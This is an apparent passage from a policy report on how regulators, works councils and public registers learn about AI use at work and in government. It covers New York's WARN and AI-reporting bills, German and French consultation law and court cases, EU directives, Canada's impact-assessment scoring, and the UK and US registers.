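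Layoffs are even harder to trace to AI when they come long after a company buys it. Companies can take decades to reorganise fully around a new technology, according to Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*. By the time a company lays off workers, it may also have changed its products, managers and suppliers.

Employers also have reasons to slant their answers, depending on the audience. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that makes software for managing layoffs, warned of "real reputational risk" in blaming AI, in comments republished in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Workers and politicians may react badly to news that software has taken people's jobs, while investors may welcome it. An executive who hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may find it more flattering to say that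 AI has made the company efficient. A company might also cut staff to pay for AI equipment and describe the cuts as AI-related, although no AI system has taken over the work. The same company could therefore, without lying outright, stress AI to shareholders and "economic conditions" in its state filing.

The Challenger figure is best treated as a measure of how often companies blame AI for layoffs, since the number of jobs AI has replaced could be higher or lower. New York's zero reflects the weakness of the question more than AI's effect on employment. A count that stays at zero also cannot show a trend, unlike the notice totals that Cleveland Fed economists used to forecast unemployment. The Challenger count does change, but it could rise either because AI is replacing more people or because blaming AI has become more fashionable.

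### A yearly report instead of a layoff notice

New York's legislature has tried to solve the coverage problem with a bill that would require companies to report whether or not they had cut any jobs. The AI Labor Information Act (S.8706/A.9581) passed in June 2026, by 38 votes to 22 in the Senate and 105 to 35 in the Assembly, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would have to report to the Department of Labor every year if they do business in New York.

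New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) lists what employers would have to report. They would count workers displaced by AI, hours reduced or added, new jobs created, and vacancies left unfilled because of AI, as when an insurer stops replacing its claims handlers. They would also have to describe why they use AI, how people oversee it, whether it handles sensitive personal data, and how they manage its risks. The state would publish yearly totals by industry, region and size of business.

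Recording gains as well as losses improves on layoff notices, which cover only losses. Publishing totals should also reduce the damage to an employer's reputation from answering honestly, provided that individual reports stay confidential. But employers would still decide for themselves what AI had caused. George Borrello, a Republican senator who voted against the bill, asked whether a business would have to count an advertisement it made with ChatGPT instead of hiring a marketer. He also objected to the fine of $500 a day for companies that do not report. The fine might ensure that companies file reports, but an employer could avoid it by reporting zeros, unless the state could show that they were false.

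Borrello suggested that the department survey employers instead. A confidential survey of a sample of companies would cost businesses less, and trained interviewers could ask everyone about causation in the same way. But companies with the most to hide might decline to take part. Mandatory reporting would include those companies, but it would not make their estimates reliable.

Hochul had not signed the Act by early September, when its supporters were urging her to decide (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026). Giella's December survey of state rules mentions only the WARN question for New York, which suggests the Act was still not law. New York governors often sign or veto bills from the June session as late as December.

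Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a similar proposal in Congress in 2025, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Businesses and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor when they cut jobs because of AI, and the department would publish a report on the results. Two Democratic representatives and a Republican delegate introduced a House version in June 2026. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, said the data would also cover hiring and retraining. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. A national report would allow comparisons between states, but it would depend on the same estimates by employers.

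### What a safety overseer could learn

Legislators designed these rules to track employment, but an official concerned about AI safety could also learn from them if employers answered truthfully. Suppose a Californian insurer reports that it is laying off 120 claims handlers in Fresno because "generative AI" will assess claims. The official learns that the insurer trusts AI to do this work, and could ask the insurance regulator to look into it. If the state's quarterly totals showed many such notices, they would suggest where a shared fault could do the most harm.

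A layoff notice would not identify the model. An official reading it would not know whether the system could refuse a claim without human approval, what records it could read or how often it made mistakes. The notice might also arrive late, since a careful employer would probably run the system for months before dismissing the people who did the work. An employer that gave AI a dangerous amount of control but kept all its staff would not have to file a notice.

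Legislators have considered requiring more disclosure. Under a June draft of SB 951, an employer that stopped hiring because of AI would have had to name the companies that developed, sold or leased the system and explain its purpose, according to a California Legislature analysis. A separate New York proposal, the automation displacement protection act, would make employers name the supplier of any AI system that displaces workers. An official who heard of a fault in one product could use suppliers' names to find some of the employers that relied on it. The AI Labor Information Act would require companies to answer questions about human oversight and risk management even where no one loses a job. But the answers would go to a labour department that may lack the expertise to judge them, and the published totals would not show how each company answered.

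The most direct approach is to require employers to disclose where they use AI, whatever its effect on jobs. A Californian bill to do this died in the Assembly's appropriations committee in 2026. The state's main union federation plans to revive it, according to Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings* (2026). The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, said it did not know everywhere companies were using AI. For now, it infers what employers might be using from the products technology companies sell.

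## What do works councils learn when an employer introduces AI?

In Germany, unlike in California, employers with a works council must tell the council about AI at the planning stage. The council can then ask for documents, hire an expert and often delay the introduction until the two sides agree. French councils have weaker powers, but French courts have made employers switch off AI tools that they introduced without consulting staff. A German survey suggests that many councils are still told too little or too late. Neither country has a routine way for a regulator to find out what councils learn.

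### Buying an AI assistant in Germany

Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act* explains that staff at a private German company with at least five adult workers may elect a works council, but the law does not require them to. If they do not elect one, nobody holds the rights described below.

Suppose an engineering company with 600 staff and a works council plans to buy an AI assistant that drafts emails and summarises meetings. Its dashboard shows managers how much each employee uses the assistant. Germany's Works Constitution Act, available in English from the Federal Ministry of Justice, sets out what must happen next.

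Under section 90, the company must tell the council about its plan "in due time" and hand over the necessary documents. The section explicitly covers the use of AI. It does not list the documents, but for this assistant they would probably include the supplier's description, the planned uses and the data the product records about staff. The company must also discuss the likely effects on people's work with the council, early enough for its objections to influence the plan. Under section 80, the council can ask for any other documents it needs, and the company must normally provide a knowledgeable employee to answer its questions.

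Only the company can stop the purchase at this stage. It risks a fine of up to €10,000 if it gives the council false, incomplete or late information, but that amount is unlikely to matter much to a business of this size.

The council may then want help in understanding the documents. A German works council can usually bring in an outside expert only if its work requires one, and the employer can dispute that need. Since 2021, section 80(3) has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer pays, but the two sides still have to agree on details such as who the expert is and what the work will cost, and the employer might dispute whether the product is AI at all. The expert sees the employer's documents, owes the same duty of secrecy as the council, and gives the council an assessment, but cannot stop the purchase.

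The council's main power comes from section 87(1) no. 6, which gives it a right of co-decision over technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". The Federal Labour Court reads "designed to" as covering any device capable of monitoring staff, whether or not the employer intends to use it that way. German courts have applied the rule to an Outlook calendar and an Excel spreadsheet, according to the law-firm alliance Ius Laboris. An AI assistant with a usage dashboard clearly qualifies, and it would probably qualify without the dashboard if the company could look up each person's activity.

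The company therefore needs the council's agreement before it switches the assistant on. If it goes ahead without it, the council can ask a labour court to stop it. If the two sides agree, they sign a works agreement, a written contract that binds the company and protects every employee. It might let managers see usage totals for a department but not for a person, and require the company to delete the logs after 30 days.

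If the company and the works council cannot agree, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides choose an independent chair together or have a labour court appoint one. The chair votes only if the first vote is tied, and so decides the outcome whenever each side's members vote together. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement. Either side has two weeks to challenge it in court on the ground that the committee exceeded its powers. The company also pays for these proceedings.

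A works council can use co-decision to hold up the assistant, but a committee can approve it over the council's objection, usually with conditions. A 2026 guide for companies from the CHRO Association, which represents heads of personnel, calls co-decision a veto right, which is accurate only until the committee decides.

Co-decision also makes the right to information more valuable. A €10,000 fine gives the company little reason to answer difficult questions about the product. But if the council can refuse to sign until it has seen the supplier's documents, withholding them will delay the company's project.

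The broad reading of section 87 may not last. According to GÖRG's *IT co-determination updates*, the Federal Administrative Court, which hears disputes about staff councils in the public sector, reads an almost identical rule more narrowly. The court applies the rule only if the technology puts staff under actual "monitoring pressure". If the Federal Labour Court adopted that test, councils in private companies would lose their say over many ordinary programs.

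### Why a Hamburg works council could not stop ChatGPT

Another employer let its staff use AI without needing the council's agreement. It published guidelines and a manual on its intranet that allowed employees to use tools such as ChatGPT for work if they labelled the results. The company did not supply the tools, so employees had to open private accounts at their own expense and use them through a web browser, according to Littler's *Germany*, an account by lawyers who acted in the case. The group works council, which represents staff across several related companies, asked the Hamburg Labour Court for an urgent order to stop this.

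The court refused the council's request on 16 January 2024. The council had argued that the guidelines regulated employees' conduct, which section 87 also makes a matter for co-decision. According to SHRM, an association of personnel managers, the court held that they regulated only how employees did their work, which an employer may decide alone. It also rejected the argument about monitoring, because the company had not installed ChatGPT on its equipment and could not look into employees' private accounts. OpenAI might record what employees typed, but the employer could not use those records to monitor them.

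The German law firm SKW Schwarz therefore thinks the decisive factor was how the company provided the tool. If the company had bought business accounts that let its administrators see each person's use, the council would probably have won. The ruling also left in place the council's right to information under section 90. Co-decision goes further than a right to information and consultation, as Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* points out.

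The outcome gives employers an awkward incentive, because the company avoided co-decision by choosing the arrangement that gave it the least control over its own data. It could not check whether staff were pasting customers' details into their accounts, and it had no logs to examine if something went wrong. The case is a weak precedent, because it was an urgent application to a court of first instance and other courts are free to disagree.

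### When French courts suspend AI tools

French companies with at least 50 employees must inform and consult their social and economic committee, the French form of works council, before introducing new technology. The employer may ignore the committee's opinion but cannot go ahead until the consultation has finished, according to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026).

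The first important AI case came from Nanterre, near Paris. A company presented several AI applications to its works council in January 2024 but did not open a formal consultation until 26 September. In November the council went to court, complaining that staff were already using the tools. The company replied that it was only testing them, according to *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, an account of the case by the law firm CMS. On 14 February 2025 the judge ordered the company to suspend the tools until the consultation ended. Some had been in use for several months, which the judge considered a first stage of implementation rather than an experiment.

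A court in Créteil then issued an order in July 2025 against a press group that had introduced generative AI. According to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, this was the first French court to rely expressly on the rule about new technology. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal suspended AI tools at a specialist media company. The company had argued that some of its journalists already used AI on their own initiative. The court held that technology is new if it is new to the company, however common it is elsewhere, and that informal use by staff did not remove the need for consultation.

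Disobeying these orders can be expensive. The publisher Infopro Digital had to switch off its generative AI tools until it had consulted its works councils, or pay €1,000 for each day of delay, according to the journalists' union SNJ. It also had to pay each council €5,000 in damages.

A later Nanterre case concerned software that staff at CS Group France used to record their skills and produce CVs. The company planned to replace it with two products, Cornerstone Skills and Napta. It told its central council about the plan "for information" in September 2025, and the council demanded a full consultation and an expert, according to the order of the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026). The company pointed out that the old software already contained AI and did much the same job.

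The judge accepted this but, on 29 January 2026, ordered a consultation anyway. CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* gives two reasons. The company was extending the software from two business units to everyone, and it planned to use the resulting data in important personnel decisions, including annual reviews. A company may therefore need to consult again about the same product if it changes how it uses the results. Developers of AI models face a similar question when they give an existing model more access or a more sensitive job.

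French works councils sometimes lose these cases. In September 2025 a Paris court found no duty to consult about a new version of a chatbot that answered employees' HR questions, because neither the technology nor its effect on staff had changed. In February 2026 another Paris ruling went against a council that wanted an expert to examine Microsoft's Copilot. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation* explains that the employer was offering the assistant to volunteers for four months and had not decided whether to adopt it. The judge also found little effect on anyone's work, since the company had not tied the assistant to particular tasks or jobs.

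The two "pilot" cases show how courts decide when a trial has become a deployment. Calling the project a pilot did not help the Nanterre company, because its staff had been using some of the tools for months. The Paris company, by contrast, had set an end date, kept the trial voluntary and left its final decision open. The line between a trial and a deployment is still open to argument, because the four months in Paris were hardly shorter than the "several months" in Nanterre, and an employer can extend a trial. CMS suggests that a council could fairly ask for consultation if a trial went on so long that it left nothing to decide.

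The Hamburg company and the Paris media company had both written rules for using ChatGPT. The media company had also put its own editorial assistant on its intranet, which weakened the company's case, but the main difference between the two cases was legal. The Hamburg council claimed a right of co-decision, which depended largely on whether the employer could monitor staff. The French council claimed a right to consultation, which depended on whether the tools were new to the company and likely to affect people's work. The French right is easier to establish but gives the council less power. Once the consultation is over, the French employer can introduce the tool even if the council objects, whereas a German employer subject to co-decision needs the council's agreement or the committee's decision.

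### European Union rules

Countries differ this much because EU law sets only minimum standards. Directive 2002/14/EC, the general law on informing and consulting employees, does not mention AI. Each country applies it either to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. Employers must inform and consult staff representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. They must do so early enough for the representatives to study the information and prepare a response. An AI system that replaced a company's method of scheduling shifts would probably count as a substantial change, while an assistant that drafts emails might not.

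Article 26(7) of the AI Act also requires employers, before they use a high-risk AI system at work, to tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it. In the workplace, "high-risk" mainly means systems that help to hire, promote or dismiss people, assign tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, or monitor their performance. The duty applies only once the Act's rules on high-risk systems take effect.

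Article 26(7) requires very little of the employer, who does not have to hand over documents, explain how the system reaches its results or listen to a reply. A German works council would usually learn more under section 90. Workers in countries with weak consultation rights, or at companies with no representatives, stand to gain more from Article 26(7), since it requires the employer to inform them directly.

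The Platform Work Directive is much more demanding, but it covers only people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers. Platforms must give workers' representatives detailed information about automated monitoring and decision systems before introducing or changing them. They must also consult the representatives, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to help. Workers can ask for a person to review significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

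Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch was still urging governments to act (*EU*, 2026), so it is too early to know what platforms will disclose or whether representatives will find it useful.

These laws leave gaps for workers in ordinary jobs. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) notes that some management software falls outside the AI Act's definition of AI. Data protection law covers such software if it processes personal data, but a system can respect everyone's privacy and still set unreasonable targets. The paper cites an October 2026 EU survey of small and medium-sized companies and some slightly larger ones, in which 42 per cent already used AI or algorithmic management.

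A further EU law may fill some of these gaps. The European Parliament adopted recommendations on algorithmic management in December 2025, and the Commission replied in March 2026 (European Commission, *Quality in employment and working conditions*, 2026). In July the Commission consulted unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act, and one of the five areas it asked about was AI and algorithmic management (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026).

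The responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped to have the proposal adopted in early December, but there was no sign of it in the first days of the month. Pape (2026) warned in *Towards a quality jobs act* that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five areas. According to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the Commission had not decided whether to write one directive or several laws. Once it makes a proposal, Parliament and the member states will have to agree on a text, so ordinary employers are unlikely to face new duties for some years.

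### What councils learn in practice

The best evidence on how these rights work comes from Germany. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports a 2025 telephone survey of managers at 440 companies and works council members at 233 of them. All the companies had a works council and at least 50 employees, and the survey concentrated on industries likely to use AI. It followed a similar survey in 2024.

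Although section 90 requires employers to consult the council at the planning stage, only 35 per cent of councils said that they took part in planning new technology. 53 per cent took part when the company introduced it, and 44 per cent helped to monitor its use. The question was about new technology in general, not just AI. Taking part involves more than receiving a document, so some of the other 65 per cent may have received a notice in time. But if they did, it often did not lead to the discussion that the Act requires.

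The survey also asked about AI in particular.

| What works councils reported | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough information from management to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| Enough opportunities for training | 42% | 57% |
| Used the legal right to an outside expert on AI | 16% | 17% |
| Took no steps to build up their own knowledge of AI | 70% | 51% |
| Disagreed with management about what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |
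| Companies with an agreement specifically on AI | 4 | 31 |

Councils were better informed than a year earlier, but most still did not think they had enough information to understand the systems their employer was using. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that public debate about AI has prompted managers to explain more. They also mention the AI Act, which requires companies to train staff who work with AI.

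The right to an expert has made less difference than one might expect. Five in six councils had not used it, and councils said that outside advice on AI had become harder to get. The researchers are unsure why, but general advice may no longer be enough now that councils need someone who understands a particular product. The cost of experts may also help explain the growing number of disputes over what counts as AI, since a council has no automatic right to an expert if the employer can classify the product as ordinary software.

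Agreements on AI are still uncommon, but they are spreading quickly. Among the 160 companies surveyed in both years, the number with an agreement specifically on AI rose from 2 to 12, so a change in the sample does not explain the increase. The survey counted agreements but did not examine their terms, so it cannot show how often a council persuaded an employer to turn off a monitoring feature, or whether the employer would have done so anyway.

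Councils and managers broadly agreed about AI's effect on jobs. Councils were somewhat more likely than managers to think it made individual performance more visible to managers and reduced employees' freedom to make decisions. But within a single company the two sides often gave different answers, so an outsider who asked only the employer would sometimes get a different account from the one staff would give.

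heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* describes research that divides German companies into two roughly equal groups: those where managers regularly involve the works council, and those where the council has to fight even for rights that the law guarantees. It reports that staff accept AI more readily and complain less of stressful, intensified work where the council takes part. Consultation may not be the reason, though, because a company that treats its staff well is likely both to consult them and to introduce AI considerately.

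An experiment offers more direct evidence that consultation can improve a system. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, an OECD paper by Milanez, describes simulations of an algorithmic management system with workers from three German manufacturers. Changing the system's design affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and council members then discussed the options and agreed on a design that they believed would keep the productivity gains and make the work better. The experiment shows that such a compromise is possible, but companies willing to take part are probably more cooperative than most, and nobody's job depended on the outcome.

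Evidence from outside Germany is thinner and less encouraging. The union federation industriAll Europe says that half of European Works Councils, which represent staff of multinational companies across borders, hear about restructuring only after management has decided on it. It says workers' involvement is often "a pure formality". The federation was lobbying for stronger rights when it wrote this, and restructuring differs from buying software. But late consultation would make notice of either useless, because the council could no longer influence the decision.

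### Does consultation slow companies down?

Employers' main objection is delay. Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that German councils' rights may significantly affect the timing of AI projects. The law firm Luther argues that the Federal Labour Court has misread the phrase "designed to monitor" for decades, so that practically every program now needs the council's agreement. It also argues that some councils obstruct new software merely to exercise their rights.

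A works council that can hold up a spreadsheet can also hold up software that poses no real risk, and it may use its agreement to bargain for something unrelated. The Act tells the conciliation committee to act without delay but sets no deadline. Martin Krzywdzinski, who co-wrote the survey, accepts that consultation can occasionally slow the introduction of a system, but he thinks it is worth the time.

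None of these studies measured how long the typical delay lasts. The German survey does show that councils have not prevented companies from adopting AI. In 2025, 62 per cent of the surveyed companies, all of which had works councils, used AI in regular operation, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. They might have adopted it faster without councils, but the survey had no comparison group.

French consultation normally takes one month, or two if the council appoints an expert, according to Mondaq's *Employers, anticipate the need for prior consultation*. In the first Nanterre case, the company opened the consultation about eight months after presenting its tools. If it had started in January 2024, it could have expected to finish by the end of March. Instead, it had not finished by February 2025 and was under a court order. The company caused much of that delay by starting late, but the consultation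 was also still open four and a half months after it began, so employers cannot count on the normal period once a dispute reaches court.

Companies can save time by not negotiating every product from scratch. The CHRO Association recommends a company-wide agreement on AI, with a short addition for each system, and a joint committee that meets regularly even when no purchase is under way. In France, some recent collective agreements require the employer to inform the council before a trial starts. CMS thinks a council that knows about a trial is less likely to demand a formal consultation during it. Under both approaches, the council also learns of the employer's plans earlier, so the procedure can be faster without leaving the council less informed.

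### Does the information reach a regulator?

A well-informed council may know which AI product its employer uses, what the product records, who can see the results and what went wrong in the trial. A regulator would find much of this useful, but the Works Constitution Act does not require the company or the council to send any of it to a public authority. The company must display works agreements where its staff can read them, but it does not have to file them in a public register. A German official who wanted to know how many companies use AI to rank job applicants would learn more from the Weizenbaum Institute's survey than from the thousands of documents that councils receive. The survey put the figure at about 11 per cent of the companies it covered.

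Secrecy rules also limit what a council can volunteer. Under section 79, members may not reveal trade or business secrets that they learn through their council work and that the employer has expressly declared confidential. They may discuss these secrets with certain other bodies, including the conciliation committee and employees' representatives on the company's supervisory board, but section 79 does not list regulators among those bodies. Council members and the council's outside experts face up to a year in prison or a fine if they reveal such a secret without authority.

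The rule does not cover everything a council knows. Section 89 requires the council to help the health and safety authorities by giving them information about hazards. Suppose an AI system schedules warehouse shifts with too little rest between them. The council could report the shifts and the resulting injuries to an inspector. It would have to be more careful with the supplier's documents on how the system sets the schedule if the employer had marked them confidential. Germany's whistleblower law protects some people who disclose secrets to report lawbreaking, but a risky system is not necessarily illegal.

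Employers would share much less with a works council that could pass their documents to anyone, and suppliers would also have reason to object. But the secrecy rule could make an exception for a regulator that is itself bound to secrecy, much as it already does for the conciliation committee.

Lawsuits sometimes reveal the information. The public knows which two products CS Group France chose, and how it planned to use their results, because the council sued and the court described them in its order. But this happens only when relations have broken down and the council has the money and determination to go to court.

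The German rules could also apply to AI developers, since the Works Constitution Act makes no exception for them. A developer whose German staff had elected a council would have to inform it before introducing an unreleased model into their work, possibly months before the public learned of the model. But the council's job is to protect employees, and the documents it received would mainly concern their work. They might not cover the risk that the model could help someone outside the company carry out a cyberattack. If the company marked the model's existence as a trade secret, council members could not normally tell a regulator about it.

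The Platform Work Directive directly links oversight by workers' representatives with oversight by national authorities. The authorities can ask a platform at any time for the same detailed information about its automated systems that it gives to the representatives. They can also request the platform's evaluations of how those systems affect people, which it must carry out at least every two years with the representatives' involvement. An inspector could therefore compare the platform's account with what riders and drivers say about the system. The authorities still have to ask for the information. They can easily find out which companies run delivery and ride-hailing apps, but they have no equally simple way to identify an engineering company that has just bought an AI assistant.

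## What have impact assessments by public bodies revealed?

Canadian federal departments must publish an impact assessment before they use software to help make decisions about people. These assessments have revealed less than the rule suggests. Departments had published only 18 by 2024, and each one relied on the department's own answers. Britain and the United States keep registers of public-sector AI. Both have had large gaps, but American journalists and auditors have used the US register to find problems. The European Union will require impact assessments from December 2027.

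### What Canada's directive covers

Canada's Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets the government's internal rules, introduced the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. It applies when a system makes or supports a decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a benefit. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers even software that only summarises an applicant's file for the official who makes the final decision. It also covers pilots that affect real applicants, but not tests on sample data. French courts have drawn a less clear line between a trial and a deployment.

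About 97 institutions have to comply with the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency does not, because its founding law excludes it. The directive also does not cover national security systems, and it covers systems from before April 2020 only if a department significantly modifies them.

The guide gives examples of a material change. A department must reassess a system if it upgrades the system's abilities, applies it to a different group of people or uses it for another service. It does not have to reassess for security patches, routine maintenance or retraining that leaves the system's abilities much the same. But the department decides whether retraining has had a significant effect, so the problem of small updates that Kwon and Casper describe remains.

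### From answers to an impact level

The assessment is an online questionnaire. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, such as whether the department can reverse the decision, whether the system can explain its output and whether it uses personal information. Points for the answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Another 41 questions cover safeguards, such as consultation, data quality checks and ways to appeal, and are worth up to 77 points.

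A department deducts 15 per cent from its raw score if it earns at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points (62 of 77), and nothing otherwise. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level.

The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the second version. The level then determines what else the department must do. The main differences in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* were as follows.

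| Level | Score | Outside review | Final decision | Approval to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | The department's top official |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

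Under the 2023 directive, a department had to tell applicants in advance that it was using an automated system at Level II and above, but not at Level I. At Levels III and IV, it also had to explain each refusal to the applicant.

### Scoring a benefits-screening system

Suppose a department wants to use a system that recommends which disability benefit applications to refuse. The points below are invented, but the maximums are real.

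| Risk area | Maximum | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 55 | 24 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 90 |

A score of 90 is 53 per cent of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III. If the department earns 61 points for safeguards, or 79 per cent, it gets no deduction and the system stays at Level III. One more point brings the department to 81 per cent and lets it deduct 13.5 points from the raw score. The new score is 76.5, or 45 per cent, which puts the system at Level II. The department could then let the system refuse applications without an official making the final decision. It would no longer need its top official's approval or have to give each refused applicant an individual explanation.

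The deduction has the reasonable aim of encouraging safeguards. It changes the level only for systems near the bottom of a band, which at Level III means those with raw scores from about 86 to 99. But for these systems, a single answer about safeguards can remove the requirement for a human decision, which is probably the most important safeguard. The department can also miss up to 15 points' worth of safeguards and still qualify for the deduction.

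A department can also lower its score by not knowing the answers to questions about risk, because the Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option for any question they cannot answer. On questions about safeguards, the same rule counts against the department. If the department had bought the screening system and could not answer risk questions worth six points, its raw score would fall to 84, just under 50 per cent, and the system would be at Level II without any deduction.

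Departments must be ready to show evidence for their answers on request, which should discourage them from making answers up. The outside review is a stronger check, but it starts only at Level II, so when a department scores its system at Level I, no outside expert has the chance to dispute the score.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a system that manages the workload of recalculating employment insurance claims. The system scored 30 points for risk and 29 for safeguards, which was too few to reduce the risk score, and it was rated Level I. The department therefore needed no outside review and did not have to notify claimants. The low rating may well be right, since officers still recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. But readers have to trust the department on most of the answers behind the rating.

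### How many systems have an assessment?

The figure of 18 assessments comes from *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* (The Conversation, 2024). In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of AI systems, which listed more than 400 systems at 42 institutions (*Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, Government of Canada, 2025).

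Nobody can calculate from the register how many systems lack a required assessment, because it does not link its entries to assessments or show which systems needed one. It would be wrong to put the number at nearly 400, since some of the listed systems are still in development, others have been retired, and many do not help to make decisions about anyone. The directive also covers some software that is not AI and might not appear in the register. In her review, *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Teresa Scassa notes that only some of the assessments are on the government's open data portal, although all are supposed to be. She recommends linking the register's entries to the assessments, which would let anyone look for gaps.

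The Government of Canada says it built the register from existing records, including published assessments and responses to access-to-information requests and to questions from members of parliament. This shows that the assessments gave the centre of government only a partial picture of where departments used AI. It does not prove that departments broke the directive, which was never meant to capture every use of AI.

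The register leaves out much of what an overseer would want to know. Each entry describes what a system does, who built it, what kind of data it uses and whether the department tells people about it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use, mainly to improve efficiency. The entries contained little information about how much discretion officials kept, what training they received or what they did when a system was uncertain. Das and colleagues argue that the register presents AI as a reliable tool rather than as part of decisions that people might want to contest.

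The researchers studied the register rather than the systems, so their findings do not show that officials lacked training or discretion. The government also described the register as an early version for consultation, and some omissions may reflect the records it had. But in its commitment to the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, the government had promised to publish how each model was trained and what measures were in place to find bias and check quality. The first version had no fields for this information.

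Assessments have also been published late. The original directive required departments to complete an assessment before launching a system but set no such deadline for publishing it. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, from a review that began in 2022, listed the timing of publication among the directive's problems. Since April 2023, departments have had to publish both the assessment and the findings of any outside review before launch. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the same amendments extended the directive to internal services, so it now protects federal employees and job applicants as well as the public.

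Comparing assessments from different years also requires care because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has changed its questionnaire. The earlier version had 85 questions and a maximum raw score of 126, while the current version has 106 questions. A raw score of 30 was 24 per cent of the earlier maximum, close to the top of Level I, but is 18 per cent of the current maximum.

### The 2025 revision

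The next review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), focused on whether departments complied. It proposed that a senior official approve each assessment before publication. The same official would also approve a summary of how the system met the directive's requirements and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would publish a yearly overview. At the time, the directive required departments to publish information about their systems, but not to confirm their compliance to the Secretariat.

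Officials also wanted departments to notify people about Level I systems, and to record complaints and cases where staff overrode a system. They proposed to stop accepting a journal article about a system in place of outside review, because journal referees were unlikely to examine all the technical and ethical questions. But they also proposed removing the duty to release the government's own source code.

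According to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, the Treasury Board published the revised directive in June 2025 and departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply. The Secretariat's current guidance confirms that departments must approve, review and update their assessments. It also refers to a second reporting duty in addition to the earlier one on effectiveness, which matches the proposed compliance summary.

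A summary sent before launch should be more useful to the Secretariat than a document on a public website, because it goes to the office responsible for the directive, although the department still writes it. If a department wrongly decides that the directive does not apply, it will send neither an assessment nor a summary, and the Secretariat may not notice. A register with links to assessments would help, because people could see which systems had no link and ask why.

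### The British and American registers

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for publishing what a tool does, why an organisation uses it, what data it relies on and how people oversee it. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. Scassa considers the British register a good example for Canada because every entry lists the same kinds of information. The register's weakness was its small number of entries. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, reported in March 2025 that public bodies had published only 33 records by that January.

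A short register can omit problems that a public body's own assessment has found. The Department for Work and Pensions tested a model that flags claims for benefit advances as possible fraud, and found that it wrongly picked out people from some groups more often than others. Outsiders learned of this only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, knew to ask for the department's analysis through a freedom of information request. The Guardian reported the findings in December 2024.

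The American inventory is much larger. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to list their uses of AI, except classified ones. Winters (2022) showed in *Two key AI transparency measures from Executive Orders remain largely unfulfilled* that agencies were slow to start. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho then searched for each agency's inventory and found that nearly half of the agencies had not published one, despite public evidence that they used machine learning.

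GAO, the congressional auditor, examined federal agencies' AI inventories in 2023. According to Sumability's *Federal Agencies Lagging in AI Management and Transparency*, 20 of 23 agencies reported about 1,200 current or planned uses, but only five gave comprehensive information and 15 had incomplete or inaccurate inventories. GAO found that ten of the 23 had met all the AI requirements that applied to them, including the inventory.

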